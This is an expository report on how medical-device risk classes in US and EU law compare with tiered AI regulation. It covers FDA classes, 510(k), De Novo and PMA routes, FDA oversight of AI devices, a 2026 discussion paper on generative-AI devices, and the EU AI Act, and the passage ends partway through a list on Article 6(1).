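# Medical device risk classes as a template for tiered AI regulation

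## Risk classes for medical devices in the United States and Europe, 1976 to 2021

A medical device risk class is a legal category that determines how much regulation a product faces before and after it goes on sale. The United States has used three classes since 1976, and the European Union now uses four. With these classes, the same body of law can set different requirements for tongue depressors and artificial heart valves.

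Like medical devices, AI products vary widely, from spam filters to software that helps diagnose cancer. Can lawmakers grade the rules for AI as they have for devices? The question is hardest for a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products.

### Why Congress did not copy drug law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both drugs and devices in the United States, but until 1976 it had little authority over devices before they were sold. A 1938 statute prohibited adulterated and misbranded devices but required premarket review only for new drugs. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. President Kennedy proposed putting devices under essentially the same system.

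Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, considered that plan unworkable because of the products already on the market. His account appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010). In 1958 Congress gave makers of food additives three years to get existing products approved, then had to pass two more laws to extend the deadline. The 1962 drug law left the FDA with 8,000 applications for older drugs, and 48 years later 20 products still had no final decision. Devices could have created a backlog of the same size. Junod, in *Commemorating the 40th Anniversary of the 1976 Medical Device Amendments*, reports that a mid-1970s inventory found 8,000 devices from 1,000 firms.

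Meanwhile the FDA had begun to treat some devices as drugs, because the 1938 definitions of the two overlapped. In 1969 the Supreme Court agreed that an antibiotic-sensitivity disc, a laboratory tool that never touches a patient, was a drug. The FDA also regulated contact lenses, pregnancy tests and bone cement as drugs. Unless Congress wrote a law for devices, the FDA would continue to do this.

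President Nixon ordered a review, chaired by Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute. The Cooper Committee reported in September 1970 and proposed three classes based on how much regulation each device needed: general controls alone for the first, standards for the second, and a review before sale for the third. Hutt credits the report with establishing that devices, which makers continually modify, are not drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine's *History of Medical-Device Legislation and Regulation in the United States* (2011), Congress concluded that, because devices varied so widely, uniform treatment was neither necessary nor ideal.

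By 1975, reports had linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, to at least 16 deaths. Injuries from medical devices created political pressure for the Medical Device Amendments, which President Ford signed on 28 May 1976.

### Three classes, sorted by the control they need

The general controls apply to devices of every class. Makers must register with the FDA, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and label their products honestly. The FDA can require reports of injuries or ban a dangerous product. Later amendments have exempted many low-risk devices from some of these requirements.

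Class I covers devices for which general controls are enough. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* gives the elastic bandage as an example.

Class II adds special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. These may include performance standards, patient registries, testing guidelines or surveillance after sale. An infusion pump, which feeds drugs or fluids into a patient at a set rate, is a Class II device.

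Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, also need premarket approval (PMA), a full review of the evidence that they are safe and effective.

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts devices into three classes by whether the available controls can give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The classes are commonly described as low, medium and high risk, which is roughly right. A device goes into Class III if regulators lack the information to conclude that general or special controls would suffice, and if the device also supports life, matters substantially for preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

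*Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026), by the head of the FDA's device centre, describes the US device classes by the "degree of regulation necessary". An infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose can kill, but it is in Class II, the middle class, because regulators have judged that special controls can manage the danger. A device they know little about can still be in Class I if it has no vital purpose and presents no unreasonable risk. As knowledge grows, the FDA may also move a type of device from Class III to Class II if it finds that special controls would be enough. A legislature that borrowed this test for AI would need to know which controls work on a given system, which it could not learn from a ranking of dangers.

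### The routes to market

A type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in Class III. Its maker must obtain premarket approval (PMA) unless it can show, in one of two main ways, that the device belongs in a lower class.

The usual one is 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the 1938 act. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and sends the FDA a notification claiming that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The comparison runs in this order:

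1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it does not, the claim fails.
2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, the FDA can find it equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and that it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route for new devices that have no predicate but pose little danger. At first a maker could use it only after filing a 510(k) notification and failing; since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly. The maker recommends a class and, if it recommends Class II, drafts the special controls. The FDA has 120 days by statute to decide, and it may decline if the device is not of low to moderate risk. A successful De Novo device becomes a predicate for others, so the first maker's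 draft can shape the rules for its competitors.

A premarket approval (PMA) application must rely on its own evidence, including full reports of clinical and other studies of the device's safety and effectiveness. It also covers the device's components, principles of operation, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling. The 1976 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide, with advice from an outside panel where needed. The agency can also attach conditions to an approval, such as further studies after the device goes on sale.

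In a clinical study, a maker must test on people a device that it may not yet sell. The 1976 law allows this through the investigational device exemption, which lets a maker supply an unapproved device for a study. When the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on people, must approve the study first. For other devices, the board's approval is generally enough.

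### What "intended use" means in law

A product's intended use helps determine whether it is a medical device and which predicates it can claim. The FDA also judges the product's safety and effectiveness for the users and conditions named in the labelling, weighing probable benefit against probable harm.

FDA regulations define a device's intended use by the maker's objective intent rather than its private wishes. The agency can infer that intent from labels, advertising, spoken claims, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale. In a 510(k) review, however, the FDA must work from the proposed labelling. If it expects that doctors will probably use the device for something the label leaves out, and that this could cause harm, it can require the labelling to state the limitation. If the maker adds the statement and the device meets the test of equivalence, the FDA must clear it.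 A foreseeable but unstated use therefore leads to a warning and does not change the device's class.

European law defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use for which it is intended according to the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and sales statements, and as specified in its clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) reproduces this definition. A maker cannot disclaim a use on the label and promote it in an advertisement. Most of the evidence of intended use still comes from the maker, however, in both Europe and the United States.

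### How the American scheme worked in practice

The FDA spent far more time reviewing devices through one of the two main routes than through the other. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Justice Stevens wrote that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each PMA submission and 20 on each 510(k) notification. Both figures come from a 1987 congressional hearing. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* repeats the higher figure but cites *Lohr* for it, so the brief is not independent evidence. The figures show how differently the FDA treated the two kinds of submission in the 1980s, but they can't be used to estimate its current workload.

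The Congressional Research Service found that, of the devices makers had listed with the FDA in fiscal year 2016, about 63% were exempt from premarket review, 35% were on the market through 510(k) and 1% through PMA, the expensive route. These are shares of listed products, so a bandage and a pacemaker count equally.

Congress wanted most products to avoid full review, but not Class III devices. For years, most Class III devices avoided it anyway. The 1976 law let existing Class III devices stay on sale until the FDA called for PMA applications for each type, and it let new devices equivalent to them enter the market through 510(k). The FDA was slow to call for the applications. According to the Supreme Court, nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices had entered the market as substantial equivalents by 1983.

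The Medtronic pacemaker lead at issue in *Lohr* took this route. Medtronic notified the FDA in October 1982, and the FDA cleared the lead by the end of November, warning in its letter that the finding was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received the lead in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. The Court allowed her to sue under state law.

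In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine criticized the 510(k) process mainly because it tests a device's similarity to an earlier one (*Key Medical-Device Legislative and Regulatory Actions*, 2011). When the FDA sorted the pre-1976 devices into classes, which it finished only in 1988, it looked at types of device and did not assess whether individual products were safe and effective. Those products then served as predicates, the earlier devices to which new ones claimed equivalence. Newly cleared devices became predicates in turn, so a long chain of clearances could trace back to a product that nobody had reviewed. Because the law obliged the FDA to accept almost any lawfully marketed predicate, one poor decision could justify others.

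The committee also found that the FDA lacked the money and staff to handle the PMA reviews and reclassifications that findings of "not equivalent" would require. Between 1976 and 2009, the agency rejected the claim of equivalence in only 1 to 4% of notifications a year. High success rates are weak evidence of lenient review, however. In 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA approved 98% of the PMA applications it accepted for review and found equivalence in 85% of the 510(k) notifications. Makers with weak data may avoid the PMA route because it is harder. The Institute also conceded that long clinical use gave at least some confidence in the older Class II devices.

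General controls are by definition not enough for Class II devices, yet the Congressional Research Service reported in 2016 that only 15% of Class II device types were subject to special controls. For the rest, Class II status added little beyond the 510(k) comparison.

The committee urged the FDA to stop using 510(k) for Class III devices as soon as possible; 25 types were still eligible in 2011. The FDA had already started a programme in 2009 to settle the leftover types, either by calling for PMA applications or by moving them to a lower class. In its wider response to critics, the agency kept the system but reviewed its procedures, changed some of them and planned a new national system for evaluating devices. It had never claimed that clearance certified a device as safe, and the Supreme Court had accepted that reading. Tarver, writing in 2026, still counts 510(k) among the central pathways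 and credits the framework with timely access and appropriate rigour. The FDA's response addresses the complaint about neglected Class III devices better than the complaint about similarity, which concerns the design of the statute.

### The European regulation and its four classes

Since May 2021, Europe has classified medical devices under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. It has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers determine a device's class by applying the 22 rules in Annex VIII. Rules 1 to 4 cover non-invasive devices, 5 to 8 invasive devices, 9 to 13 active devices (those that run on a power source, and software), and 14 to 22 special cases. If several rules apply to a device, the strictest one determines its class.

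Many rules depend on physical facts, such as how long a device stays in the body, how it enters and what it touches. A surgically invasive device meant to be used for up to 30 days is normally in Class IIa. One meant to stay longer is normally in Class IIb, and one meant specifically for direct contact with the heart is in Class III, however brief the contact. Under other rules, a dressing that acts as a mechanical barrier is in Class I, a condom is in Class IIb and a breast implant is in Class III.

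An unfamiliar device in the United States begins in the top class, and its maker must make the case for a lower one. Europe's MDR instead has residual rules for non-invasive devices, active devices and software. These rules put any such device not covered by a more specific rule in the lowest class, so novelty alone does not raise a device's class.

A device's class determines its conformity assessment, the procedure by which the maker shows that the device meets the law. Makers of most Class I devices do this alone. Devices in Class IIa and above need a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to check products and makers before sale. It audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical files for every Class III device and for a sample of most devices in the middle classes. No central agency comparable to the FDA approves devices for the whole EU.

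### One app under Rule 11

Software rarely harms anyone by touching them. The danger lies in wrong information, and Rule 11 of the MDR, which the European Commission has since proposed to rewrite, addresses it as follows:

- Software that supplies information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is Class IIa.
- It rises to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or a surgical intervention.
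- It rises to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software for monitoring physiological processes is IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is Class I.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, reads the first line as describing how medical software works in general. On that reading, nearly all such software is in class IIa or higher, and the last line covers very little. The group's guidance, which does not bind the courts, also softens the rule slightly by asking whether a decision based on wrong information is "reasonably likely" to have the harmful effect. The group revised the guidance in June 2025. A draft of the revision posted by the trade association Pharma Deutschland leaves Rule 11 unchanged and confirms that the rule covers software that estimates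 the risk of a future disease.

A hypothetical phone app compares a photograph of skin with a library of labelled pictures and displays the closest match. In this example, the code and the library stay the same, and only the maker's stated purpose changes.

| Stated purpose | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help shoppers choose a shade of make-up | None | No medical purpose, so the app is not a medical device |
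| Help a pharmacist recognise mild acne | IIa | It informs a diagnosis, and an error is unlikely to do serious harm |
| Help a doctor decide whether an infected wound needs surgery | IIb | The decision may lead to a surgical intervention |
| Help a dermatologist decide whether a mole is a melanoma | III | A missed melanoma can kill |

The last row follows the guidance, which puts melanoma image analysis in Class III. If a maker claimed all three medical purposes, its device would also be in Class III, because the strictest rule applies, and the maker would need clinical evidence for each claim. But a worried customer could still use the acne version to check a mole. That version would be as likely to miss a melanoma as the Class III version, and it would still be a Class IIa device.

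The app can be classified only because its maker can state a definite purpose for it. The boundaries of the medical software must also be clear. Where hospital software mixes billing with dose calculation, the European guidance says the maker should identify the medical modules, and only those come under device law. The assessment applies to a particular version. An American maker with a PMA needs further approval, with limited exceptions, before changing the device's specifications, components, labelling or method of manufacture, and a European software maker must check after a change whether the software's class has changed too. The Cooper Committee had distinguished devices from drugs because makers keep modifying devices, but the law that followed still reviews them one version at a time. This became a problem when makers of AI devices wanted to retrain their products after sale.

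## The FDA's regulation of AI devices, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result that no doctor has to interpret. The software checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

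Abràmoff and colleagues published the maker's trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none of them already diagnosed with retinopathy, at 10 American primary care clinics. Clinic staff ran the camera after a short training course. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades served as the correct answers.

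The FDA's analysis covered 819 people. The software detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The other 25 got a result advising them to come back in a year. The software correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 people who did not have more than mild retinopathy, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the minimum targets the maker had set before the trial, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

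IDx-DR had no predicate, so its maker took the De Novo route. The FDA identified two main dangers, missed disease and needless referral, and put the device in Class II because it concluded that special controls could manage both. The controls require clinical evidence of accuracy, training for operators and a protocol that states what degree of software change could affect safety or effectiveness. They apply to every later device of the same type, so a competitor that names IDx-DR as its predicate must submit its own clinical data.

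### Changes after clearance

Developers improve a machine-learning model by retraining it on new data. Ordinarily, the maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) notification before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so frequent retraining would mean frequent filings. But the results of retraining are hard to predict. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, several times, changing only the random starting point of its final layer. Its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

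The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits it with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, describes how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. If a later change follows the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. By then the agency had accepted some plans, the first in 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

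In a hypothetical example from the 2019 paper, software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still catches at least as many real emergencies. The maker retrains the model, tests it as the plan requires, finds fewer false alarms and no loss of sensitivity, and releases the update. The maker then discovers that the model can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The plan covered better detection but not prediction, so the maker needs a new review before it can advertise this ability.

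A PCCP thus loosens control over the model but keeps the intended use fixed. It is also designed for models that change in distinct steps, each of which the maker can test before release. The Norwegian Directorate of Health reports that, as of November 2024, the FDA had approved no device that continues to learn during use.

### Software that the law does not count as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device. It excludes software for running a clinic's administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying medical data. It also excludes some decision support, meaning software that advises on a patient's care, if the software meets four conditions:

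1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitoring instrument.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

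IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyses images, and it would fail the last two as well.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The 2022 version said that software should offer a list of options, and treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that the product was a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy does not change the statute, so a later administration could withdraw it without going to Congress.

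The exclusions influence what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers concentrate on administrative work and following up established guidelines while they wait for the FDA to say what it would require of more ambitious tools.

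### The devices the FDA has authorised

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted 950 in August 2024 and over 1,250 in July 2025. Of the 1,247 devices in Kim's breakdown, 1,195 (96%) came through 510(k) and the other 52 through De Novo or premarket approval. Sixteen devices were in Class III and the rest in Class II.

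In the best recent study of recalls, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, about 6% of the total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial on record, but the study cannot show that a trial would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of the recalls, perhaps because their products are more widely used and so have more chances to fail.

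There is little evidence on testing before sale. Kim cites a 2024 study that found makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of authorised AI devices. This figure understates how many were tested, since a maker may run a study and leave it out of the public summary. He also cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading medical scans, 70 of which did worse on data from sources not used in their development. Performance fell by five percentage points or less for about half of the systems, but by more than 20 for a few. The review covered published research systems, so it is weak evidence about the average FDA-cleared product, but it does show why a maker's internal results are a poor substitute for a test at other hospitals.

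### Have the classes lost their meaning?

Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, argues that they have. The FDA assigns a class to each category of product, and the category depends on what the product is for and seldom on how it works. Software that outlines organs with deep learning can therefore share a category with software that lets a radiologist adjust an image's brightness. Class II includes both an AI program that analyses snoring and one that assesses a stroke in its first six hours.

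His second complaint is that none of the five largest categories of AI device, which hold nearly half of all those authorised, has special controls that deal with machine learning. Makers can place new AI products in categories that predate the technology, then claim equivalence to products that contain no AI. Kim traced the predicates of WRDensity, a 2020 AI product for assessing breast density, to 1991, as far back as the FDA's records went, and found that many contained no AI.

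The equivalence test works poorly for machine learning. An engineer can predict that two catheters with the same dimensions and materials will behave alike, but two models with the same architecture and training data may have learned different things. Kim would treat any device that depends on a machine-learning model as higher risk by default. He considers three kinds of reform: amending the device rules, regulating medical AI as a drug, or creating a new centre for it within the FDA.

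Parts of this argument are weaker than others. The snoring program and the stroke program can both belong in Class II if special controls would manage the risks of each. Kim notes that 22% of all non-exempt devices authorised from 2016 to 2024 were in Class III, against 1.3% of the AI devices, but this may be because Class III includes many implants and life-supporting machines, while most AI devices analyse images. He also describes 510(k) as having no testing requirements, although reviewers can ask for clinical data when a device's technology differs from its predicate's. The complaint about missing controls is stronger, and it fits what the Congressional Research Service found for Class II devices in general.

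The FDA maintains that the existing scheme can adapt. In a paper for its advisory committee in November 2024, it wrote that its approach to generative AI devices had much in common with its approach to AI devices in general. PCCPs and the special controls for IDx-DR are examples of adaptation. Opinion outside the agency was already divided. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that after the committee met, the trade association AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency's pathways updated. The record so far supports the FDA's view most strongly for products that were plainly the first of their kind and had to go through De Novo, but it supports Kim's view where a maker could fit its product into an existing category.

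### UpDoc, a cleared device with a language model

UpDoc's software talks to patients between appointments. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) on 23 December 2025 (K253281), according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, says the software has a narrow function and works under a clinician's supervision. A language model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol inside the product governs the care.

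Yet in September 2026 a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any generative AI device. The two accounts are compatible if the FDA does not count products that use a language model only to talk with patients. That exclusion would be reasonable, since the fixed protocol can be tested in the ordinary way. But a patient can misunderstand a badly worded question, or the model can record the answer incorrectly, and the protocol would then use wrong information.

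### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. On its page for the paper, the FDA says that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it could adopt the paper's ideas under its present powers. In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, regulatory specialist Lenz (2026) judges that the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring after sale may need new law.

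The paper grades each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. At the bottom is information that does not direct the user, such as a cardiovascular risk score. Next comes information that directs an action, then software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally software that acts alone. The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the paper's examples:

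| What the software does | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department; how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A function's place on the grid depends on what the software does in practice. A maker cannot make pointed advice less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". Reviewers would assess whole realistic conversations, because a chat that opens with general information may end by telling the patient what to do. They would also count errors in both directions, so software that sent everyone to hospital would fail. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains that the FDA is considering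 placing functions higher on the consequences axis if users cannot check the output. This approach goes further than a 510(k) review, which relies on the proposed labelling.

Covington points out that the paper does not say how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. It also does not help a developer decide whether a product is a device.

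#### Tests modelled on the training of doctors

A tester cannot try every question that patients might type into a chatbot, just as an examiner cannot test a young doctor on every case he or she will meet. The FDA therefore proposes to assess competence as medicine does, with examinations followed by supervised practice. The maker would test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, and good scores for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

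The examinations are large sets of non-clinical tests, which the paper calls benchmarking. They cover ten elements in four groups:

- Safety: whether the device recognises an emergency, stays within its permitted scope when a user tries to push it out, and admits uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly.
- Generalisability: whether answers stay consistent when someone rephrases the question, and whether the device works equally well for different groups of patients.
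- Agentic competence, for devices that carry out tasks in several steps: whether the device notices when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

Independent experts would grade the open-ended answers. Another language model could grade them instead, but it too would have to be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer.

The next step is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five methods in rising order of rigour. The maker can run the device on past patients' data, run it in a clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge how it handles real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. Where no single answer is correct, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. Lenz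 finds the methods reasonable and largely familiar under other names. But a maker normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do, and Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary.

#### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for closer monitoring after a device reaches the market. A maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or the model change.

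Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring catches them after they have reached patients, and it works only if someone acts on the results. Kim doubts that the FDA would, given its record on surveillance and timely intervention. Either side can cite the recall figures, which show that many faults come to light soon after sale, when monitoring would find them, but also that the devices reached the market with those faults.

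Lenz notes that the FDA has offered to accept such a trade in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. A current pilot, TEMPO, partly makes this trade. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

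#### A file for the underlying model

Many makers of generative AI devices build on another company's general-purpose model and know little about how it was made. The FDA suggests that model developers could give the agency this information in confidence, in a voluntary master file. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its safeguards, and include a commitment to give notice of updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own submission, with the developer's permission. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement, which lets a capsule manufacturer show its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug companies that use the capsules.

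The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Disclosure is needed most when the model changes. A PCCP works because the device maker decides when to retrain, but a supplier may replace its model on its own schedule. The FDA asks what contracts or technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to such a change.

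### What the commenters want

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One disagreement is over the grid's purpose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to guide evidence and risk management, but opposes letting them become, in effect, a new classification system. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, also wants objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that if small differences in position on the grid lead to large differences in obligations, companies will design products around the boundary.

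The Chamber also rejects the presumption that software for patients is riskier than software for doctors. It argues that a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is true, but the FDA is concerned with whether anyone can catch a mistake, and a patient alone at home often cannot. On testing, the Chamber would stop describing devices as competent and measure each one on the specific tasks its maker claims it can do, because passing a competency test might suggest a general, human-like ability that the device does not have.

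There is also disagreement about who should be responsible for these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Industry has resisted some of the duties this could bring. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, in earlier comments on AI monitoring, opposed universal postmarket requirements and asked the FDA to rely on makers' existing quality systems. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks monitoring standards are still too loose. She expects vendors to keep their products working well but says that, in her experience, they don't always do so.

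## What the EU AI Act took from device law, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, five weeks before the MDR began to apply. The EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It covers AI in every sector, so an AI medical device sold in Europe can fall under both laws.

### The Act's tiers

The Act sorts AI mainly by use:

- Prohibited practices include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.
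- High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. They also include AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Their makers must meet detailed requirements before sale.
- Transparency duties apply where AI could mislead people. A chatbot must let users know that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
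- All other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act.

Duties from more than one tier can apply to the same system, so users of a high-risk chatbot must also be told that they are talking to a machine. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models.

### What the drafters borrowed

Much of the Act's structure comes from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product-safety law since 2008. Under this model, legislators set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A maker assesses its product, with a notified body's help if the product is risky enough, and then applies the CE mark. The EU regulates toys, machinery and medical devices this way.

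The Commission acknowledged this borrowing in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal. For products already under the framework, including devices, it planned to add the AI requirements to the existing conformity assessment. The requirements themselves, such as human oversight and good data, drew on ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the Commission.

In its impact assessment, the Commission compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, a risk-based law for all sectors, and mandatory rules for all AI. It chose the risk-based law, with voluntary codes of conduct for less risky systems. Congress had also rejected uniform rules for devices in 1976, but the Commission could have reached the same conclusion independently.

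Some of the Act's wording is closer to the MDR than to the 2008 general framework. The Act and the MDR both describe risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the product's entire lifecycle, and they define intended purpose in very similar terms. Both give makers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died and two days for certain emergencies. The 2008 framework has no definition of intended purpose and no such deadlines, so the drafters very probably took these parts from device law.

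The Act's recitals do not mention the FDA, and there is much less evidence that it directly influenced the Act. The closest parallel concerns AI that keeps learning after sale. Under the Act, a change to such a system does not require a new assessment if the maker specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it. The FDA had proposed a similar approach, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), two years before the Commission published its draft. The Commission could have copied the idea, but any regulator of software that changes would face the same problem.

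The American term reached Europe later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the MDR and let a maker and its notified body agree on a "predetermined change control plan" where appropriate.

### The two laws compared

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board, which also represents the member states, endorsed joint guidance on how the laws fit together. The guidance, MDCG (2025), does not bind the courts. The main points of comparison are these:

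| | MDR | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Taken from the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation | Taken from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation |
| Risk management | Covers health and safety | Also covers fundamental rights |
| Technical file | Describes the design, the software and the clinical evidence | Also describes the data, the computing resources used and the arrangements for human oversight |
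| Check before sale | Notified body for Class IIa and above, and for some Class I devices | Notified body if the product already needs one; self-assessment for most Annex III uses |
| After sale | Surveillance and incident reports | Monitoring and incident reports, with automatic logs of the system's operation |

The AI Act has a single high-risk tier, whereas the MDR has four classes. An exam-marking program and a system that helps to run a power grid are both in that tier. The Act's requirements take account of a system's intended purpose, so a maker can do more for a more dangerous system, but the law does not set levels within the tier.

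Most makers of Annex III systems also assess themselves. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception and need a notified body unless they have fully applied the recognised standards. The MDR mostly reserves self-assessment for the lowest class. Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can declare its own product compliant, even though the product is in the most heavily regulated tier that the law permits.

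That company must consider discrimination as well as safety, because the Act protects fundamental rights. Violations of these rights are harder to test for than physical injury. An engineer can count missed tumours, but people disagree about what makes a ranking of job applicants fair.

The Act does not require an equivalent of clinical evidence. A maker must test its system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and the system must be suitably accurate. But the maker does not have to run a study showing that people are better off when an organisation uses the system. The maker of the ranking software can comply without showing that employers who use it hire better workers. The MDR separately requires a clinical evaluation for devices, but Annex III systems outside medicine have no second law that requires comparable evidence.

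The Act treats new uses more like the MDR does than like American device law, which initially puts new types of device in the top class. A new use of AI that appears neither in Annex III nor in a regulated product stays outside the high-risk tier until the EU adds it to the list.

### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

Article 6(1) of the Act uses device law to decide which medical AI is high-risk. Suppose the hypothetical skin app now uses a trained neural network to find the closest match, and its maker offers it to pharmacists for recognising mild acne, which puts it in Class IIa.

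1. The first step is to decide whether the product contains an AI system. The Act's definition covers software that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or similar outputs, and the app does this.
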